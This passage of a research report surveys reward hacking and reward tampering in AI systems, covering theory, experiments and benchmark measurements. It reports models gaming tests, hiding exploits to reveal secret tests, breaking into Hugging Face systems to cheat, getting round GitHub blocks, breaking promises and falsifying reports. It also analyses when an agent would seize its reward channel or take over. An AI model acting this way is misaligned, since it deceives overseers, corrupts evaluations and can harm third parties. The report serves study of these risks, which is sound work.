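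Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Across all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. To get a proxy of the first kind, the designer must specify the goal's ranking perfectly, and the agent can learn nothing from a proxy that scores every policy the same.

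*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains geometrically why a policy change can raise one reward function's score while lowering another's. At each policy, each reward function has a direction in which small changes to the policy raise its score fastest. If two reward functions have different directions at some policy, some small change to it will raise one score and lower the other. This is ruled out only when the directions agree at every policy, in which case the two functions rank all policies the same way.

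### What restricting the policies changes

The problem remains even if the designer considers only policies that a good learner would reach, whether that means policies that score within some small margin of the best on the proxy or policies that are almost deterministic. Both groups still leave room to adjust the probabilities slightly in every direction, so the proof applies to them too.

Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward and any finite list of policies, some useful proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small gap in this theorem by adding the condition that the policies must differ along more than one dimension. If a robot's policies differ only in how often it cleans the kitchen, a reward function can only rank more cleaning higher, rank it lower, or rank all the policies equally, so no useful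 proxy can differ from the goal without reversing it.

The theorem shows that a safe proxy exists, but the designer may have picked another one. Restricted to whole rooms and no coin tosses, the robot has only eight policies, yet the attic-only proxy is still hackable. The restriction does give the designer a list short enough to check. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shortens the list to two, a trusted reference policy and the policy that does best under a repaired proxy, and proves that the repaired proxy is unhackable on that list. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the change from one of those policies to the other.

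In Byrnes's contract, the designer could restrict the agent to buying listed shares through one broker. That would remove most opportunities for fraud, but also most ways to make $1 billion.

Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict. It counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely an agent is to find it. It also counts behaviour with a low proxy score and excellent real results, which is rarely a worry because an agent is unlikely to arrive at such behaviour while learning from the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and argues that a better one should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. The theorem therefore shows that almost any proxy could go wrong, but not how likely that is.

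The result still matters for narrow tasks. A goal like "make $1 billion" is much simpler than human values, but that doesn't make it safe, because the designer also cares about other things and the narrow reward is a proxy for all of them. According to Skalse and colleagues, the narrow reward and the designer's full reward will invariably be hackable unless something limits the policies or the optimisation.

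### Influencing which condition applies

So far the condition has stayed fixed, but in practice designers often revise their conditions, and the agent's behaviour can affect the revisions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it.

In one example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. If the answer is "banker", being a banker earns a reward of 10 and is easy. If the answer is "doctor", being a doctor earns a reward of 1 and is hard. The kind of learning this is depends on what the parents would say.

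- Suppose the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child picks its own reward function by picking a parent, so it asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. The process is *riggable*, because the agent's actions change the reward function it should expect to end up with.
- Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, it expects an even mixture of the two reward functions, worth 5.5. The process is *unriggable*, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice still decides the outcome.
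- Suppose the parents always agree, and either answer is equally likely. The correct career is now a fact about the world that the child can discover but not alter. The process is *uninfluenceable*.

An agent can have an incentive to rig its reward even when rigging scores worse under every possible reward function. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. The child still asks her and collects 9. Asking the father would have scored better under both functions, but it would have left the child with the doctor function and a reward of 1.

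An agent may also avoid asking a question whose answer would change its reward function. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. An agent that asked neither parent stayed evenly uncertain between the two careers, so it valued the money at 5, half its full value of 10. It learned to go straight to the money, for a nominal reward of 4.9 after a small charge for moving. By the correct standard it earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. The agent could predict the parents' answer, but under the rules its reward function changed only if it asked.

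An unriggable process can still be manipulated in this way. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions. The chance that it is rewarded for a White win is still one half, so the process counts as unriggable. But the agent is now rewarded when its own side loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

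Byrnes's contract contains such a learning process. The agent is supposed to ask in advance what counts as funny business, but it can choose when to ask, whom to ask and how much to reveal. If the designer would approve "aggressive tax planning" in general but reject the actual scheme, the agent has an incentive to ask the general question. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Some proposed agent designs rely on an uninfluenceable process, which requires the designer to settle a great deal beforehand. Fixing the condition in advance makes it harder to rig but lets the agent plan around a condition that won't change. Keeping discretion avoids this problem but makes the condition easier to rig.

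### How often do recent models game their scores?

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. By June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, was reporting that recent models gamed its tasks. Rogero reproduces the rates of gaming under five prompts. The rate was 80% with the original wording and stayed at 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added. It was 70% when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, and also when it included a story about helping Alzheimer's research. It was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the systems know users don't want this behaviour and do it anyway. It also describes a small trial on real software tasks in which an agent's code often passed every automated test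 but very rarely passed a human review.

Rates are much lower on other tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, cites METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5 gamed 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. On *EvilGenie*'s own unambiguous tasks, the rate was 0.7%.

Several measurements from 2026 again found high rates of gaming. According to Rogero, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of the MirrorCode test in about 80% of its attempts. In June, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful runs.

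Gaming on this scale makes it hard to tell what a model can do. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. For example, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR usually reports the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol's figure is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

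The newest results differ sharply between developers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports on a tracker that the safety firm Gray Swan launched in December. Its reward-hacking test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and counts tampering with the scorer as well as gaming. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

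A low cheating rate could mean that a model has stopped cheating or that it recognises the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found evidence of the second in one of Anthropic's newest models. In an environment built to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work on one environment. But when peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations seemed so honest that peralice at first blamed the grader. The model had claimed to use numbers that differed from those in its code. In June, METR raised a related worry about Sol, that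 if later models show much less visible misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection.

The rates also depend on how many loopholes a test contains. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack the tests. The audit confirmed exploits for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, but for only 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. Some tests checked only unrelated work, so a submission that ignored the problem earned full reward. The audit includes a tested fix for every exploit it confirmed on these two benchmarks. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four of its agent benchmarks were vulnerable to some degree, either through leaked project histories or through web searches for reference solutions. After the developer of the Laguna models removed the leaked histories, an AI judge and human reviewers found no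 significant gaming by the two models.

These results don't support a single rate of gaming for "current AI". *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to exploit one kind of loophole did not predict its behaviour with another. Studies also disagree on whether more capable models game more. Rogero cites two that found they generally do, each with one model family as an exception, and a third that found the opposite.

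### How stricter conditions can encourage seizure

The obvious response to gaming is to make the condition for reward stricter, but this also makes waiting less rewarding for an agent that could seize the channel. The earlier model of seizing and waiting can show this effect, again with invented numbers.

Suppose the patient agent from the worked case can earn 0.95 per period by gaming a loose condition or 0.4 by honest work, and an attempt to seize the reward channel would succeed 35% of the time. With the same horizon and the same risks of losing its reward as before, gaming is worth 47.7, seizing 31.8 and honest work 20.1, so the agent games the condition. If the designer closes the loophole and changes nothing else, the agent's best remaining option is to seize the channel. To make honest work more attractive than seizing, the designer would have to raise what honest work earns from 0.4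 to about 0.64 per period.

Long delays have a similar effect even on an honest agent. In the original worked example, where waiting earned a reward of 0.8 per period, the agent needed a 44% chance of success before it would try to seize the channel. If every reward arrives 50 periods late, and undelivered rewards lapse when the arrangement ends, a 16% chance is enough. If the designer can choose whether to give the reward, the agent also risks never receiving it. In a passage quoted in *Reward button alignment*, Bostrom suggests that an AI would worry that its operator might change his mind, raise the standard or fail to notice that the AI had done its part. Together, these risks might exceed the risk of trying to seize the reward mechanism.

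When a loophole is closed, current models already try harder ones. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried to get round the block with other commands. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Stealing answers in this way is still an attempt to meet the release condition, but it takes much the same skills as breaking into a reward channel.

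## Would a trained system care about the reward signal itself?

Comparing seizing reward with waiting for it makes sense only if the agent wants reward, which this report has assumed so far. Designers train modern systems with reward rather than programming them to want it, and researchers disagree about what the systems end up wanting. For example, a model that breaks into a server to find the answers to its test is trying to pass, but it may not care about the reward that passing produces.

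### The number on the box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, argues that a capable enough learner would pursue the reward signal itself. Cohen explained the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The argument uses an imaginary magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, always correctly reporting how good the world is. The designer points a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The box measures exactly what the designer wants, which removes the usual worry about a badly chosen measure.

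The agent has to learn from experience what its reward depends on. Two explanations fit everything it has seen:

- The reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the *distal* model, because the box is far from the agent's own computation.
- The reward equals the number the camera sees. Cohen calls this the *proximal* model.

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so past data can't favour either model. The models' predictions differ only for things the agent hasn't tried. If the agent holds a paper marked 1 in front of the camera, the distal model predicts that the reward will still match the number on the box, and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. The agent tries this and gets 1, which is evidence that it can get the maximum reward without improving the world.

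The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares an agent that has learned such a trick to a heroin addict, except that the agent would still think clearly.

More training doesn't easily rule out the proximal model. Suppose the designer sometimes shows the camera a false number and presses a button to tell the agent that this reward doesn't count. The distal model still fits the evidence, but so does a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is whatever the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. Cohen thinks enough such complications might stop an agent from considering the proximal model at all, and would like researchers to find out whether they do.

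The designer could also add a second signal that reports tampering. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, points out that a sufficiently capable agent could eventually interfere with that signal too.

### Six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions. In a 2022 essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated how likely each one is to fail for a given share of very advanced agents whose builders are not trying to avoid the problem.

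| Assumption | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human | 10% chance of failing for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | 40% chance of failing for at least 40% |
| 3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model | 25% chance of failing for at least 35% |
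| 4. Testing the two models against each other costs it little | 30% chance of failing for at least 30% |
| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | 15% chance of failing for at least 10% |
| 6. It can beat a weaker agent at any game it is possible to win | 5% chance of failing for at least 1% |

Cohen deliberately made these figures generous to sceptics and warns that they may not reflect how he would really rank the assumptions. He gives a 10% chance that every such agent breaks at least one assumption. The first four assumptions lead to the agent trying the piece of paper, and the last two concern whether it could then overpower anyone who objected.

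Assumption 2 gets the highest figure partly because Cohen has designed a very pessimistic agent that avoids trying new things and so violates it. He adds that a system trained to stay close to human behaviour might violate it by accident.

Whether Assumption 3 holds depends on the setting. For a program that has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one about a computer on Earth whose memory records who won, so the program would never test the more complicated theory. An agent that works in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so representing the proximal model adds little complexity.

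Assumption 4 fails for an agent with a short horizon, because even a quick experiment uses up much of the time it cares about. Cohen later realised that it also fails for an agent that no longer sees its reward and so cannot run the test.

The first assumption is the weakest on the question of what a trained system wants, although Cohen thinks it is unlikely to fail. He takes it to mean that the agent will investigate where its reward comes from in order to get more of it. But an agent could understand the source of its reward perfectly and still not want the reward. Many people know which drugs would give them intense pleasure and don't want to take them. The assumption as written covers only whether the agent understands the source of its reward, but the argument also requires the agent to want the reward.

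### Reward as a reinforcer

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning won't, in general, produce agents whose main aim is reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Given a choice between pizza without the reward it normally brings and that reward without the pizza, such an agent takes the reward. It may do this without having any explicit idea of reward.

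His case starts from what reward does in training. REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods of the kind he has in mind, runs a policy and then changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ gives the change in θ that would raise this probability fastest. The return Gₜ and a small constant α set the size of the change. The policy takes the state as its input and need never receive the reward. In this formula, reward determines how strongly training reinforces what the agent has just done, and isn't something the agent looks at and pursues. Turner suggests saying "cognition-updater" instead of "reward" to avoid the word's pleasant associations.

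Suppose a designer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the processes active in the robot's network at the time, which are recognising trash and moving an arm. Later the robot learns what the button does. It has never acted for the sake of being reinforced, so Turner sees no reason why it would start now. If it has come to care about putting trash away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and ignore trash. A robot that hit the button by accident early in training might come to value pressing it, so Turner would keep the button out of reach until the robot could foresee how pressing it would change its behaviour.

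Turner thinks it is a mistake to argue, as people commonly do, that training must produce agents that want reward because it keeps whatever earns reward. The same reasoning would imply that evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, made that their overriding aim, and it didn't. Training also selects for wanting anything that regularly accompanies reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

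In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and PPO. "Model-free" means that the agent learns what to do without using a model of the world to predict the results of its actions. He also says in the essay that he had not yet analysed language models, which learn from large amounts of text before any reinforcement learning begins. This gap is serious because Turner expects an agent to start thinking about reward only after it has formed other habits, which then have a head start. A language model's training text includes discussion of rewards, tests and graders, so the model could already think about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training could then reinforce those thoughts.

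Turner doesn't claim that reward optimisers are impossible. If an agent already acts with reward in mind, training will reinforce that way of thinking, and he expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some lesser degree. He also accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that real training would produce anything like AIXI. Others think he has the general rule backwards. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern considers reward the real target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter.

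Even if Turner is right and the AI doesn't want reward, it might still seize the button. A footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target* quotes Quintin Pope, who thinks the AI would probably want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values.

### Can an agent earn reward without trying to?

Cohen finds it implausible that an agent could collect reward far better than any human, across all kinds of tasks, without trying to. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. Habits from earlier games are only partly useful, so to do well it has to use its first few attempts at each game to learn what raises the score. Cohen argues that using the score to work out what to do, and then doing it, amounts to deliberately maximising reward. He thinks an agent that had found this strategy effective in games would at least consider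 it elsewhere.

He agrees that a chess program could be very good at earning reward while trying only to win at chess. In the interview he says that "it believes reward comes from winning" and "it just wants to win" describe the same program. He prefers the first description because it draws attention to how strongly the program must be biased towards one explanation of its reward.

Cohen calls evolution a slow and rather stupid optimiser that learns only from lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks are too new for it to have adapted human behaviour to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could anticipate sperm banks and train an agent to use them. He therefore expects future algorithms to weed out policies that neglect reward much faster than evolution weeds out people who neglect to pass on their genes. He also thinks people are a poor guide to reinforcement learners,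 because many human desires are innate.

The video-game argument shows that some capable agents have to pay attention to a score, but not that they want the score for its own sake. People learning a new game also watch the score, but most would get little satisfaction from typing in a higher one. They treat the score as evidence of how well they are playing, and a number they typed in themselves wouldn't be evidence of that. An agent that treated its score this way would have no use for the piece of paper. However, games in which no player can edit the score reward both attitudes equally, so success at them doesn't reveal which one an agent has learned.

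An agent could also tamper without wanting reward itself. Cohen gives the example of a chatbot whose goal becomes hearing users say "perfect, that's great". It could get the same result by interfering with its microphone's input.

### How a planner comes to want the button

Steven Byrnes expects some agents to want an event of this kind, such as a press of the reward button. The agent in *Reward button alignment* uses a model of the world to imagine what its plans would lead to, and a learned *value function* to judge how good that would be. It carries out a plan that looks good and then corrects the value function in the light of the reward that follows. The correction, known as temporal-difference learning, has this standard form:

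V(s) ← V(s) + α(R + γV(s′) − V(s))

V(s) is the value the agent gives to situation s, R is the reward that follows, s′ is the next situation, and α sets how fast the agent learns. The bracket measures how much better things went than the agent expected.

Suppose the agent sees the designer press the button, immediately gets a reward of 1, and expects nothing of value afterwards (the numbers here are invented). If α is 0.5, the value the agent assigns to seeing a press rises from 0 to 0.5 after the first press, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. Any plan that ends in a press now looks attractive to the agent. Byrnes thinks a few presses would be enough for an agent that learns as people do. Someone who has enjoyed one meal at a restaurant can work out how to get back, even if roadworks mean taking a different bus, without thousands of practice trips.

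He expects this result only if the designer meets several conditions:

- The agent experiences some real presses. Hearing about the button isn't enough, just as people get addicted to drugs by taking them and not by learning that they exist.
- It can see each press, perhaps on video, so that an obvious event reliably comes just before the reward.
- Any other source of reward, such as a curiosity drive, is much weaker than the button. To be safe, the designer can switch the others off and reset the value function to zero.
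- The agent already understands the world fairly well before the first press.
- The designer builds up a record of pressing the button when promised, so that the agent trusts the offer.

In the comments under the essay, Byrnes explains how this fits with Turner's view. He thinks Turner was mostly considering model-free methods, whereas his own subject is agents that plan. He also agrees with what he takes to be Turner's claim, that an AI will not inevitably want the button, and adds that a designer could deliberately build one that does.

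He also describes how a designer could avoid this result by hiding the button. After the agent sends an email, the designer pauses it, scores the email and restarts it with the reward already arriving. Sending a good email feels satisfying to the agent, and it never sees a button press that it could come to want. Byrnes still considers this a bad plan, because he expects the agent to learn to value *seeming* to do the task, and to avoid getting caught instead of avoiding misbehaviour.

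One commenter doubts that even a visible button would produce a lasting desire. Human addicts often wish they didn't want the drug, so a clever AI might regard its craving for button presses as foreign and get rid of it. Byrnes replies that addicts have many other drives competing with the drug, so he would have the designer remove the agent's other drives first. That would be difficult with a language model, whose earlier training leaves it with many habits and apparent preferences. Byrnes's account is therefore more convincing for the brain-like agents he has in mind than for current chatbots.

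### Why it might leave the wire alone

Wanting the button pressed is different from wanting the reward that follows. Byrnes compares it to wanting food when hungry. Eating produces reward in the brain, but the person wants to eat rather than to get the reward. An agent that wants button presses has a reason to take the button or force people to press it, but it may have no interest in the wire behind the button, even if it knows exactly what the wire does.

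The agent uses its current value function to judge a plan to open the wall and short the wire. That function has learned from button presses and never from a shorted wire. The plan includes no button press, so the agent sees it as pointless damage. The agent might even see the plan as harmful if it foresees that a shorted wire would make it stop caring about the button.

This indifference is fragile. If the agent ever shorts the wire, even by accident, it gets reward, its value function changes, and it will want to short the wire again. Continued learning would strengthen that desire, though it would remove some other odd ones, because an agent that started pressing other red buttons would get no reward and lose interest. Byrnes also acknowledges that it is hard to predict how an agent's desires would carry over to situations unlike any it has met. With enough power, the agent might drug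 people so that they wanted to press the button, or build more buttons and connect them to itself.

Cohen's agent, by contrast, looks for whatever its reward depends on. It would test the camera, the program that reads the digits and any other part of the reward process it could reach. A strong guard on the button might therefore stop Byrnes's agent for a while, but Cohen's would look for a way around it.

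Training can also make an AI more likely to target some links than others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) considers an AI that wants a high reward number in the log files. If it edits the log without changing the reward that training uses, the edit is not reinforced, so training would not favour an AI that pursues the logged number in this way.

### Reward now, reward later, or being chosen

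A system could also want something close to reward. In January 2026, Alex Mallen argued in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* that the reasons to expect a system to seek reward apply equally to some related motives. Training and testing select which tendencies survive into the deployed system. A motive that aims directly at surviving this selection, or at a close cause of surviving it, is simple and works in every training task. Mallen calls systems with these motives *fitness-seekers*. They differ from schemers, which perform well in training only as a means to a long-term goal.

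*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses a related definition, under which a model is reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behaviour. This covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means to another goal. The difference affects whether a model would seize its reward, because a model that wants approval only as a means will stop pursuing it when it finds a better way to reach its goal.

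**Reward on the current task.** The familiar kind of reward-seeker wants reward on the current episode. Mallen defines this episode as all the actions that share a reward with the present one. An episode can be shorter than a conversation. For example, if a developer separately rewards a model for confessing its mistakes, the confession is its own episode. An episode can also be longer than a conversation if a single reward covers work from many conversations.

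Such a system will seize the channel if doing so raises its reward before the episode ends. If a bug allowed it, the system would overwrite the reward that training uses, even if its work failed the tests and the logs showed a low score. Because it cares only about the current episode, it cares little about getting caught afterwards and has no reason to wait for a better opportunity in a later one.

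Episode length therefore limits how ambitious a worthwhile seizure can be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that honest work earns 0.8 per period, while a seizure takes 10 periods to prepare, earns nothing during that time and then yields 1 per period. Even a seizure certain to succeed is worthwhile only in an episode of more than 50 periods. In an episode of 100 periods, a seizure needs an 89% chance of success.

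A system might care about something even narrower than reward on the episode. Mallen describes one that chooses each action only for that action's own return, the Gₜ of the standard model. When a language model gets a single reward at the end of its work, this system normally behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the episode. But a large seizure takes many actions, and the system would choose the ones that finally control the reward only for their own returns, so it would have no reason to share that reward with the earlier actions that helped. Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, because the system would give up almost nothing by sharing.

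**Reward over the long run.** A system that wants reward over months or years is the patient agent of the earlier calculations, which may work honestly until its odds of seizing the reward channel improve. A system that seeks reward on the episode would behave much the same if it regarded its whole deployment as one long episode. Mallen adds that even a slight interest in long-term power could lead an otherwise short-sighted system to undermine its developers when it would lose little immediate reward by doing so.

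**Being selected or deployed.** An influence-seeker wants to be the system deployed after training, and it will give up reward to achieve that. Its target is the process that decides which system gets deployed, so a reward button is useful to it only if presses affect that decision. It leaves the button alone if taking it would lead the developer to replace the system. Mallen expects an influence-seeker to behave well while it is weak, but considers it a high takeover risk once it is strong enough, because nobody can replace a system that has total power.

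Mallen proposes *honest tests* to tell these systems apart. The developer truthfully offers a system full control of its own training inside an isolated container and watches whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that wants reward on the current episode should accept, even if it knows the developer will then refuse to deploy it, while an influence-seeker should decline. The test works only if the system believes the offer, but it has good reason to suspect that the developer will interrupt it and train the behaviour away.

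What a reward-seeker would do after training is less clear, because there may no longer be any reward to seize. It might go on acting as if every task could still be part of training, or it might act on its other motives once it was confident that nobody was scoring it. Mallen also doubts that any of these motives would survive long reflection by a very capable system, partly because ideas such as "reward" don't apply well to many situations it would face.

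In May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* said that the misbehaviour of current AI systems was still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembled fitness-seeking. Developers who notice such behaviour will naturally try to train it away, but Mallen warns that this could leave them with a reward-seeker that has learned to distrust honest tests, or an influence-seeker that passes them.

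## Have trained systems sought or tampered with their reward?

Trained language models have both sought reward and tampered with it, though most of the evidence comes from experiments that researchers designed to elicit this behaviour. Seeking and tampering need separate evidence. A model that seeks reward may leave the reward channel alone, because doing what its grader likes is often the easiest way to get more. Nor does tampering show that a model seeks reward, since it may simply have learned a habit of cheating on checks.

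### How to tell whether a model follows its grader

Good work usually looks the same whether a model cares about the task or about its grader. Axel Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, avoided this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what models believed about their grader and measured whether the models' behaviour changed as a result.

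Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt would be simpler but less reliable. A model might not believe the claims, which are false and often absurd (one is that OpenAI's leaders insist on double quotation marks in code), or it might suspect a test. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

The researchers instead fine-tuned models (trained them further) on invented blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers from a world in which the belief was true, using about 4,600 documents for each world. The documents described what somebody preferred or rewarded but never how AI models responded, because a model could simply have copied that behaviour.

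The researchers' first version of the method failed. If the documents mention only the grader's taste, a model may infer that everyone else shares it. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional EU law that required list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and began to write comprehensions.

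The final method therefore makes two authorities disagree:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions.
4. Subtract the second rate from the first.

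If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, then

gap = R(grader for, users against) − R(grader against, users for)

A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of about zero. One that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the users has a gap of −100. Because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, the researchers mostly compare log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), instead of rates.

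To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it suggests that the method is better at comparing two versions of a model than at measuring how strongly any one model favours its grader.

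### What changed as OpenAI trained o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. The researchers tested three points of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each direction of each conflict, making 36 copies of every checkpoint.

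Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against all three rivals. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the gap changed little, so training had not just made the model more responsive to authority in general. The researchers also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or remembered more of them because they reasoned for longer, but neither explained the trend.

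The rise was clear on short Python tasks but small and inconsistent on more realistic programming exercises. The researchers don't know why, but the models may have recalled the documents less often in the more complicated setting.

Changing quotation marks to please a grader is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave the model a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

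| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. In a second test, the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator. The gap was again small early in training and large later.

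The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before any fine-tuning, so the documents didn't cause the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. Training on code that has to pass tests may have already taught the late checkpoint to expect graders to reward finished tasks.

Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty made it more salient to the model, regardless of who the documents said favoured it. This could explain part of the late checkpoint's fall to 9%, but probably not the 78-point gap, because both copies had trained on documents about honesty.

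In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against broken commitments. It then reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, made the promise and decided to break it. Models don't always spell out such reasoning. In other tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%.

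These numbers come from unfinished checkpoints of a single training run, tested mostly on short, simple tasks. The checkpoints lacked the safety training that released models receive, so the numbers don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, or newer models. The researchers also had to assume that fine-tuning changed only the targeted beliefs. They adjusted the method many times before it worked reliably, so if a new model showed no gap, it would be unclear whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

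Chance variation between fine-tuning runs is a smaller worry. Five runs of one setting on a smaller model gave rates between 82% and 86%. Those runs shared most of their documents and used an earlier recipe, so the true variation is probably larger, but it would have to be many times larger to produce a 78-point gap.

The model's motive is harder to infer from the gap. The late checkpoint did what it believed the grader would reward, as would an agent that works for presses of a reward button, but none of these tests gave it a chance to press the button itself. It may want the grader's approval, or it may treat the grader's standard as the definition of a job well done, in which case it would have no use for a score it had written itself. The experiment shows that the grader's supposed preferences strongly affected the model's behaviour, which is necessary but not sufficient for the sort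 of reward-seeking that leads to seizure.

### Can rewarding a cheat create a reward-seeker?

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. Redwood had given them coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests, whatever the method. Both learned to edit the test files. Because the tests determined the reward, the models were tampering with their reward channel, and training reinforced this behavior.

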